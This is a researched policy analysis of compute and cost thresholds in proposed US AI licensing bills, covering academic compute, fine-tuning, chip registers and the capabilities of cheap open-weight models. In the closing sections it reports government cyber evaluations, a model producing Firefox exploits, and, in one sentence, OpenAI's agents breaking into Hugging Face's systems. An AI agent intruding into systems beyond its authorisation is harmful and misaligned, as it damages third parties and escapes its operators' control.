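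Some later public projects would not have qualified for the exemption. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models with their data and code so that other researchers can study how they work. Olmo 2 32B has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Apertus 70B, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A group of American universities training a similar model would have had to register under RAAIA and test the model every month, and might have needed permits if the model scored well.

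Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's tier. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is about the same size as Llama 3 8B and can run on a good home computer, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice RAAIA's limit.

The table prices each model's computation at $2 per H100-hour. The developers paid different amounts, and some used other chips.

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Initial position under RAAIA |
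|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Volunteer researchers | 3.9 × 10^23 | $540,000 | Tier 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1 million | Tier 1 |
| Olmo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | Tier 2 or higher |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 1.8 × 10^24 | $2.5 million | Tier 2 or higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million | Tier 2 or higher |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.75 million | Tier 2 or higher |
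| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | Tier 2 or higher |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | $690 million | Tier 2 or higher |

Grok 4 is the only model in the table trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run. Its computation would still cost less than $1 billion at these prices. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student's analysis of Epoch AI's database, found cost estimates for 224 models, the highest of which was $388 million.

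If RAIA's $1 billion limit applied to the computing cost of a single model, the bill might not cover any model with a published cost estimate. Counting salaries and failed experiments would bring some models closer to the limit. Companies have probably also trained larger models without publishing the details, so this reading might not exempt every developer.

The limit would be much easier to reach if it applied to everything a developer spends on training. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That includes running models for customers, but if even a tenth went to training, the training total was almost $1 billion in three months. In 2023 Anthropic's entire compute bill was $433 million, so it would have been exempt that year if the limit applied to annual training spending. A developer can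 therefore go from exempt to covered within three years, but only if it grows enormously.

A fixed limit also gives developers a reason to stop training early. The Allen Institute could have kept Olmo 2 32B in Tier 1 by using 5.2 trillion tokens instead of about 6 trillion. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that some developers might train only up to a threshold and release models more prone to error and bias than they would have been with more training. A public project close to the limit would be especially tempted, since it could avoid months of reporting by giving up a little quality.

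### What academics can train

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, the month the Center for AI Policy announced RAAIA. The typical researcher could use four chips for several days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The most common data-centre chip was the Nvidia A100. Four A100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 64 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

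Few respondents could rent chips to cover their shortfall, since 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Some had to wait two or three days to use their university's machines. For 41 per cent, the institution's cluster could not combine chips from several machines, which makes it hard to train models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The work that respondents described reflects these limits. Between 70 and 80 per cent used chips for fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 57 per cent used them to analyse models. Only 17 per cent did pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a language or image model, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

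Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long academics would need to reproduce well-known models. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model made for research, would take 18 days on four A100s with the best settings and 41 days with ordinary ones. Its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which requires roughly 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of RAAIA's limit. The better settings mostly reduce the time the chips are idle, so a university can train more models in a year without moving any of them closer to Tier 2.

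The survey has weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through social media, word of mouth and academic chat groups, and about 60 per cent of respondents were doctoral students. They also asked what one person or project could use, which may be far less than a whole university owns. But the results would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for the typical academic to come near the limit. Most respondents could not get eight H100s for a month, and even that would provide only about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the limit.

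However, academic computing resources are very uneven. A professor at an American liberal arts college had one desktop computer with four gaming chips, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. Using all the Swiss chips, a training run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, compared with a little over three months on Princeton's 300 H100s. A university could therefore end up in Tier 2 if it gave one project its entire cluster, but nobody else could use the cluster during the training run.

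Large shared projects of this kind are few, but they matter to the rest of academia. A university group that cannot afford to train a 70-billion-parameter model can study Apertus, including its training data, whereas most companies do not publish theirs. If registration and monthly tests delayed such models, the groups that depend on them would also have to wait, even though they had nothing to register themselves.

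### Does a fine-tuned model inherit its tier?

How RAAIA would treat fine-tuning matters more to most academics. A researcher with four A100s for a week can do about 3 × 10^20 FLOP of fine-tuning, roughly 1/3,300 of the Tier 1 limit of 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that limit by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.4 trillion tokens, which would amount to training a new model. So almost every fine-tuned model belongs in Tier 1 if the agency counts only the new computation.

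The phrase "final training run" allows this reading, but the reading would also let a company spend $50 million on a model, fine-tune it for an afternoon and call it low-concern. A court would try hard to avoid that result.

The misdemeanour of using or improving a frontier model without a permit also counts against this reading. People usually improve an existing model by training it further, which rarely takes anything like 10^24 FLOP. If each short session turned the model into a Tier 1 system, the offence would cover very little. An adapted model therefore probably starts in the tier of the original, although the definition does not state this.

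What a student has to do would then depend on which model they fine-tune. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3 8B would stay in Tier 1 either way, because the original training and the fine-tuning together use less than 10^24 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes Apertus would first have to register a plan with the agency, even if the work took an afternoon and finished long before the first monthly test.

This could produce a great many registrations. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, passed a million public models in September 2024. Many of them are copies, compressed versions or abandoned experiments, and nobody has published how much computation went into most of them. But if only one in a hundred were a new fine-tune of a model above the limit, the agency would have had 10,000 plans to process and would have learned almost nothing from most of them.

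Epoch AI's figures are little help in estimating the number, because the institute mostly counts original training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Its larger database lists a base model for 672 of 3,237 entries, according to Malik, but gives the computation used in fine-tuning for only 259.

The draft could have solved this by exempting anyone whose own additions stay below a small share of the original computation, while leaving the original developer's duties in place. A limit of 1 per cent would let a researcher fine-tune Apertus on 150 billion tokens without registering. Someone could still remove the model's safeguards, which takes far less computation, but a registered training plan would not prevent that either. RAIA avoids the problem for small developers because a student who spends a few hundred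 dollars on fine-tuning is far below its $1 billion threshold, whichever model the student starts with.

### How many models are above the limits?

Shortly before the Center announced RAAIA, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models that used more than 10^23 FLOP. Companies made 71 of them, academic institutions made two, government bodies made two, and companies and universities jointly made the other six. Another 86 models might have been above 10^23 FLOP, but their developers had not published enough detail to confirm it.

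The figures for open-weight models particularly favour the drafters. Of the 81 models, 38 had downloadable weights, and 86 per cent of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. RAAIA would have left about 33 of these 38 largest open-weight models in Tier 1 and put about five above it. The largest, Falcon-180B, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

No published count of models above 10^24 FLOP covers 2026. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found 19 by the end of 2023, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are mostly influential, expensive or widely used. The same list had 54 models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, and the file that Malik examined in March 2026 had 491. Some of the increase comes from better searching.

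If between a quarter and a third of those 491 models were above 10^24, as in the earlier counts, that would be roughly 115 to 170 models. This is a rough guess, and probably a low one, because typical training runs have grown since 2023. It still suggests that, with the same threshold, the agency would have had several times as many developers to supervise in 2026 as when the bill came out.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might be. All 33 came from 12 companies, seven of them American. Some of the companies were fairly young, such as France's Mistral. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

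Outsiders' counts of exempt models are uncertain because models near these thresholds could fall on either side. When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's training computation, Epoch AI may infer it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models whose computation was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, which used almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch AI considers even its "confident" records accurate only to within a factor of three. Developers know their own totals much more precisely, so the uncertainty mostly affects researchers counting exempt models and officials who suspect that someone has failed to register.

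### Testing the forecasts

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold by the end of each year. They assume that the computation available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year and that 40 per cent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026. They divide that share among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. For the end of 2026, their median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 FLOP (12 to 38).

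Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method, starting with investment in the largest training runs. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database and share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence that their forecasts will hold, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some intervals were very wide. The interval for models above 10^24 by the end of 2023 ran from 13 to 44.

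Events since then only partly test these forecasts. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had already counted 33 by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning also expected zero to five models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, which is consistent with the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's middle scenario assumed growth of 18 per cent a year. The report also estimates that AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is slower than Kumar and Manning assumed.

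These signs weakly favor the lower half of the forecasts. Stanford HAI notes that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold the size of their models and training data, so a low count could reflect this secrecy. The forecasts could also overstate how many models American law would cover, because they include models that companies release only in other countries.

### Is 10^24 too low?

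Thezvi twice complained in his review that the Tier 2 threshold should have been higher, although he did not suggest a number. The strongest evidence for his view is how quickly the threshold has fallen behind the frontier. In early 2024 the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 50 times the Tier 1 limit. Grok 4 used 500 times the limit. A developer just above the threshold in 2026 is therefore much further from the frontier than a developer just above it was when the drafters chose it.

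Rahman and colleagues had warned of this the week the Center announced the bill. They calculated that if training computation kept growing fourfold each year, the largest models by 2026 would use over 1,000 times as much as a 10^24 model, and they said monitoring thresholds might have to rise. The known gap has grown more slowly, but it has still increased tenfold.

Most enacted rules set higher thresholds than RAAIA does. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York laws on frontier models. But they also describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI that requires notification of some deals involving models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of RAAIA's threshold. Since Tier 2 developers have to register and test but need no permit, RAAIA's threshold is easier to defend for reporting than for licensing.

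The drafters could also point out that very few developers were above 10^24 FLOP in April 2024, and that nearly all of them were companies with the resources to register. They also have a safety reason to keep the threshold low, because it then covers the most capable models trained with only a few times 10^24 FLOP, such as DeepSeek-R1. Raising it to 10^25 would have exempted DeepSeek-R1 from registration along with Olmo and Apertus.

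Still, thezvi's argument is stronger over several years. A threshold that mostly covered large companies in 2024 covered non-profit research by 2025, and an 8-billion-parameter model could cross it. RAAIA has no schedule for raising the threshold. Its agency must review the high-concern thresholds each year and fix any that are inadequate, but thezvi noticed that it doesn't have to ask whether they are still necessary. He wanted the review to loosen thresholds as well as tighten them. This matters most for the Tier 1 limit, because it determines whether a small developer has to deal with the agency at all.

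Kumar and Manning examine a limit that would rise automatically with the largest training run so far. If a rule covered only models within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the limit would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times what Apertus used. Public research projects would probably remain exempt as long as companies kept building bigger models.

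Under such a rule, a small developer would have to know the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret, so the agency would need to publish a figure each year. The rule would also exempt larger and larger models as the largest runs grew. Kumar and Manning point out that the rule's merits depend partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of computation or from being ahead of everyone else. An agency that feared bioweapons would worry about the absolute amount.

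### Developers, models and spending

The exempt share of developers is the hardest to calculate, because nobody keeps a register of AI developers. Under RAAIA, the exempt group would clearly include the typical respondent in Khandelwal's survey, along with anyone who trains only small models from scratch. Whether it includes people who fine-tune large models depends on what "final training run" means. Under RAIA, the 12 companies that had trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 are the obvious candidates for coverage, but there is no public list of what each has spent on training, and some may never have reached $1 billion.

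The evidence on models is better. Malik found training computation figures for 1,379 models in Epoch AI's database. The median was 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about one 290th of RAAIA's Tier 1 limit of 10^24. Only 491 models in the database were above 10^23 FLOP, so at least 64 per cent of the 1,379 would fall in Tier 1. A rough estimate of 115 to 170 models above 10^24 would put the share at around 90 per cent. The share is probably higher among all models trained from scratch, because Epoch AI looks for important models and misses most student projects.

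RAIA would exempt even more. At the top of Kumar and Manning's range, 38 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If RAIA covered all of them, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the more than 3,600 models in Epoch AI's database. The $1 billion limit would further reduce the number covered.

Very little spending would be exempt, by contrast, because a few enormous training runs use most of the computation. Kumar and Manning estimate that models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP used about 90 per cent of the computation that went into notable models in 2023. By their formula, models below 10^24 FLOP used about 2 per cent. (Elsewhere they put the share of models below 10^23 FLOP at nearly 10 per cent, which is inconsistent with their table.) If the same formula held with Grok 4 as the largest model, the share below 10^24 FLOP would be about 0.2 per cent. Their data leave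 out many small models, but even if the real share were ten times as large, RAAIA would exempt only about 2 per cent of spending on final training runs.

Under RAIA, the exempt share of spending could be anywhere from very small to 100 per cent, depending on what counts toward the bill's $1 billion limit. If the limit applies to a developer's total spending, the few companies above it account for most of the money spent on training. If it applies to the computing cost of one model, no published estimate reaches it. Better cost data would not settle which reading is correct.

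## What can still reach an exempt developer?

RAAIA's tiers determine who needs a permit, but other parts of the bill can affect developers who don't need one. Someone who trains only Tier 1 models might still have to report buying a chip, pay for harm that a model causes, or do without the larger models they build on. The agency could also lower the threshold that exempts them.

### Reporting a single chip

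Section 12 of RAAIA would set up tracking of high-performance AI hardware. In Reason, Chilson wrote that the bill would make it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form. If he is right, the duty comes with the hardware, so a professor who gives a student an old covered chip would have to file a form even if neither has ever trained a model near 10^24 FLOP.

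Chilson is probably right that the duty exists, since he quotes the list of verbs. Green-Lowe disputed Chilson's claims about weather models, open-source projects and emergency powers, but not this one. The penalty is less certain. An undocumented transfer isn't in thezvi's list of felonies and misdemeanours, though he mentions further offences that seemed standard to him. It is also unclear whether an honest mistake would count as an offence.

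Neither Chilson nor thezvi gives the cut-off for a covered chip, and thezvi asked the drafters to specify "what counts here". It might be similar to the one in American export controls. According to the Compute Law Blog, the main test in those controls is a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. For 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, the score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 16. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, so it just qualifies. An H100 scores about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a score of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 per chip.

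If RAAIA used the export test, a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, would also be in the register. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, while the older RTX 3090 scores about 2,300. Four RTX 4090s would need about 60 years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A cut-off of 10,000 would exclude both gaming chips and the A100 but include the H100. A university cluster like Princeton's, with its 300 H100s, would almost certainly be in the register, because a cut-off that excluded the H100 would leave out much of the hardware that companies use for their largest models.

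According to Epoch AI, ordinary businesses and scientific institutions, such as the American national laboratories, also own large numbers of AI chips, so the register would affect more than just a few cloud companies.

The best argument for tracking single chips is that a register with gaps is easy to evade. A smuggler who wants 1,000 chips could buy one each from 1,000 people. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling to China has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls. Jules Robins, who read RAAIA at thezvi's request, raised the possibility that developers might train a frontier model on scattered machines without assembling a large stock of specialised chips. Thezvi expected this to remain inefficient for some time. If it became practical, a regulator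 would have a stronger reason to track small holdings.

These arguments justify keeping a record of chips, but not making every owner file a form. The bill could have required manufacturers and dealers to report their sales, and private owners to report only if they held more than, say, 16 chips. Even 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This rule would still require the smuggler to report on buying a seventeenth chip, but would exempt the professor and the student.

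The Center for AI Policy described the hardware rules in its 2025 redraft as security standards and identity checks for AI data centres, which suggests a lighter burden on people with a single workstation. But the redraft defines a "high-performance AI chip" separately from a "major AI hardware cluster", so it may still include a duty that applies to individual chips.

State law wouldn't protect small owners from a federal chip register. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* describes laws that protect people's right to own and use computing hardware for lawful purposes, and notes that Montana has enacted one. These laws restrict the state's own government. If Congress created a chip register, federal law would override any conflicting state law.

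### Lawsuits and emergency orders

RAAIA's liability rules seem to apply to all AI developers, whereas its emergency powers mainly concern frontier AI. In Thezvi's summary, section 14 gives "AI developers" a duty of care and makes them strictly liable, except for genuine errors. He mentions no exemption for the lower tiers, so a small developer could owe damages for a model that never needed a permit. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits and stop work on frontier AI, which wouldn't directly affect a developer who has no permit and does no frontier work. But it could also restrict access to hardware or order a general moratorium, and a Tier 1 developer might then lose its rented chips. Chilson wrote that the agency's head could shut down the frontier industry for six months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe replied that such powers would lapse after two months unless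 the president approved. The 2025 redraft would compensate innocent parties, which might help a laboratory that lost its chips this way. An emergency order could also have a narrower trigger. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes one route to an order that begins when the auditor of a very large frontier developer finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Losing the models that small developers build on

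A rule can also hurt small developers by discouraging large ones from publishing their models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this argument in *Fortune* in August 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. She wrote that people would hesitate to build on a model if someone might later delete it. She expected academics to suffer badly because they need open models and already have far less data and computing power than large companies.

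The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, answered that he had already limited the shutdown duty to models that a developer controls. A few weeks before Li's essay, the law firm Orrick (2024) wrote that the bill's penalties could include the shutdown or deletion of covered models and their derivatives, but only those "controlled by developers", so the original developer would not have had to delete a copy on a university's own machines. Wiener also wrote, according to SecurityWeek, that the bill would not cover models already available to the public. Orrick found that no publicly disclosed model had reached the bill's compute threshold.

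Wiener's answers deal well with the fear that existing models would disappear, but not with the possibility that a large developer would keep its next model's weights private because it worried about what strangers might do with them. Academics would still have the old models, but these would fall further behind every year.

Academic work relies heavily on other people's models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a chatbot, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA for three hours on eight A100s. That took 24 chip-hours. Meta had used about 82,000 to train the original, some 3,400 times as many. Few of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed did any pre-training, but the survey doesn't show how many of the others used large companies' models, or how many could have switched to something else.

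RAAIA would have allowed Meta to publish the model behind Alpaca, because training it took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the Tier 1 limit. Even Tier 2 developers need no deployment permit, so models such as Qwen3-8B could remain available unless they scored 80 per cent on one of the agency's benchmarks. Researchers would first lose the most capable open-weight models, which matter most to those who study what such models can do and how they fail. Over time, ordinary academic work could also lose models as smaller ones reached the benchmark limit.

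Publicly funded models could replace some of the supply. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, to build open models for researchers. But a large enough model from the institute would also need permits, so public funding would help most with models below Tier 3.

Limits on training data could also affect small developers. In its recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute proposes banning training on the most dangerous "dual-use" research, meaning work that could also help someone cause harm, and restricting the use of such research in training narrow AI. A university biologist might therefore lose important training data, however little computation their model used.

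### Can the agency take the exemption away?

The Center wanted the agency to be able to change the bill's thresholds without waiting for Congress. In a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic called the redraft "overly prescriptive" and pointed to its definition of a frontier model, which in some cases used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The critic expected the definition to cover too many models at first, but thought it might later miss dangerous models if better algorithms let developers build them with less computation.

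Green-Lowe replied that section 6 lets the agency change the technical definitions by regulation, and that one deputy administrator's main task would be to keep the standards up to date. The clause he quoted explicitly includes the definition of a "high-compute AI developer". His reply answers the complaint about fixed numbers, but not the critic's other argument that permits and audits might themselves become the wrong way to govern AI.

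The agency could use this power to keep the exemption up to date by raising the 10^24 FLOP threshold as computing gets cheaper. But it could also lower the threshold and bring more university projects under the law without a vote in Congress. If the promised $1 billion limit is part of the definition of a high-compute developer, the agency could lower that too.

Technical progress gives the agency reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. The largest known training run grew about tenfold between early 2024 and 2026, so the agency would have to raise the Tier 1 limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to keep it at the same distance from the frontier. But if algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate that Aguirre cites, a run of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve after two years what had taken 10^24, and the agency would have to lower the limit to 1.6 × 10^23 to keep supervising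 the same capabilities. At $2 per chip-hour, the higher limit would exempt runs costing up to $14 million, and the lower one would exempt runs costing up to about $220,000. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told reporters in 2024 that the compute measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models.

The clause that Green-Lowe quoted favours lower thresholds. It allows changes so that the definitions "continue to adequately protect against major security risks", and gives better algorithms as an example of why a change might be needed. Raising a threshold to spare universities some paperwork doesn't obviously serve that purpose. The European Union's AI Act uses a more neutral standard. *Training Compute Thresholds* quotes a passage from the Act saying that its thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which could justify raising or lowering them.

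RAAIA has the same bias, which is why Chilson accused its drafters of creating a "one-way ratchet". He wrote that the agency's head could update the rules but would find it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them. Thezvi's complaint that the yearly review covers only whether thresholds are adequate supports this charge. Robins approved of another feature with the same bias, which would give a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough. He mentions no equivalent for someone who thinks the head is too cautious.

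Congress would have less opportunity than usual to stop a stricter rule. Major federal rules normally take effect only after a 60-day wait, but section 6(f) would let the agency skip the wait if it would leave a major security risk uncontained. A laboratory could then lose its exemption in the middle of a training run. The text that thezvi quotes keeps Congress's power to disapprove a rule, so Chilson went too far in writing that the bill would exempt the agency's head from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress cancel agency rules.

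Another clause weakens that power. An agency normally can't reissue a rule that is "substantially the same" as one that Congress has cancelled, but RAAIA would treat a rule as different if it changed a single important threshold by 20 per cent. Suppose the agency lowered the Tier 1 limit to 10^23 FLOP and Congress cancelled the change. The agency could then set a limit of 1.2 × 10^23, and if that was cancelled too, 1.44 × 10^23. It could issue 12 of these replacement rules before another 20 per cent increase took the limit back above 10^24. Cutting the agency's budget might not stop it either, if Chilson is right that it would fund itself from fees and fines. Thezvi called the 20 per cent provision "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

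The drafters could defend this bias with the argument Scher and colleagues make for their treaty, that setting a limit too high is a far worse mistake than setting it too low. But a low limit is the lesser mistake only if someone can correct it, and the ratchet makes that harder. Raising the limit later also wouldn't bring back a start-up that had closed while waiting for a permit.

A draft can give the agency some flexibility and still guarantee a minimum exemption. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. But according to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law would apply only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only new legislation could change that amount. RAAIA could similarly have let its agency adjust the compute threshold while exempting every model below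 a fixed cost. Small developers could then plan several years ahead, but the agency could not act if someone found a way to train a dangerous model for less.

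## Do the exemptions let dangerous models through?

The Center for AI Policy announced its $1 billion exemption in April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a developer could train a strong model. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, reportedly cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, at $294,000. These figures leave out earlier research, but even if the whole project had cost 100 times as much, DeepSeek would have stayed well below the limit. People who fear catastrophic AI can therefore complain that the exemptions are too generous, which is the opposite of what universities and start-ups complain about.

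### Cheap models with serious abilities

Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have been behind the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found a gap of eight points, about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tests with private questions have tended to show a wider gap than public benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

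The most detailed comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before it.

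AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated network had no defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

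Other assessments emphasise the remaining gap more. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar verdict on a newer Chinese model. On the tests summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October.

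But a model can be months behind the leaders and still be dangerous. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

These models cost very little to train by the standards of the 2025 bill. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12), or about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. Later training would add to this. Epoch AI estimates that six leading open-weight models released between July 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million to $8 million of computation. It lists no figure for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1,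 the models before GLM-5.2, but Z.ai would have needed about 160 times the computation of its earlier GLM-4.7 to reach $1 billion.

If RAIA's limit applies to the computing cost of one model, the bill would exempt all of them. If the limit applies to a developer's total spending on training, the bill might cover Alibaba or OpenAI, which have also released open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepSeek or Z.ai has spent $1 billion.

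RAAIA would have dealt with these models much better. V4-Pro used more than nine times the limit for the low-concern tier, so its developer would at least have to register and test it. AISI's results would give officials a strong reason to move it to the high-concern tier for its hacking ability. Officials would find it harder to move it there under the frontier criterion, because it is unclear from the bill whether a model four months behind counts as "very near the frontier".

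Some capable models may even fall below 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash a score of 144.9 on its index, slightly above the 143.4 of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, as the "A3B" in its technical name indicates. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the previous generation, the main run took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and would have cost less than $1 million. Alibaba would have needed about 56 trillion tokens to take the model out of RAAIA's bottom tier.

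This suggests that a limit that looked cautious in 2024 could exempt a model whose general abilities match those of a system its developer treated as potentially dangerous a year earlier. It doesn't prove that RAAIA would exempt a dangerous model, because the number of tokens is an assumption, the index doesn't measure knowledge of weapons, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

An American permit law could not stop a Chinese company from training models in China, with or without exemptions. The gap matters more for American developers, who could spend the same few million dollars at home and publish the weights without anyone's approval. A permit requirement for the leading companies might still slow these developers down if they rely on distillation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that a developer can use this method to copy much of a large model's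 behaviour at a fraction of its cost. If the permit process delayed the large model by six months, the cheap copy would probably come out later too.

Not everyone thinks governments should restrict models like GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. He thinks a defence that works against one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

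Delangue's example shows that open-weight models have defensive value, but it doesn't show whether they do more good than harm. A security company can also test its own systems with a closed model, and a developer who learns that its open weights have been misused can't withdraw them.

OpenAI used a different argument when it released gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight model, in August 2025. It first trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, and concluded that releasing the model might add to biological risk, but only slightly, because another open-weight model was already about as capable. But every later developer can make the same comparison with the latest release, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

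### Models that specialise in biology

Jules Robins worried that narrow models might acquire broad abilities, a loophole that thezvi thought the European Union had handled much worse than RAAIA's drafters. A biological model called Evo 2 is a partial test of this worry. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, announced it in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities. The model learned by predicting the next letter in DNA sequences from across the tree of life. Without being trained to, it could also distinguish harmful from harmless mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with a reported accuracy of more than 90 per cent. Evo 2 gained abilities beyond its training task, but they were all in biology. It can't write software or plan a project, which is the kind of breadth Robins had in mind.

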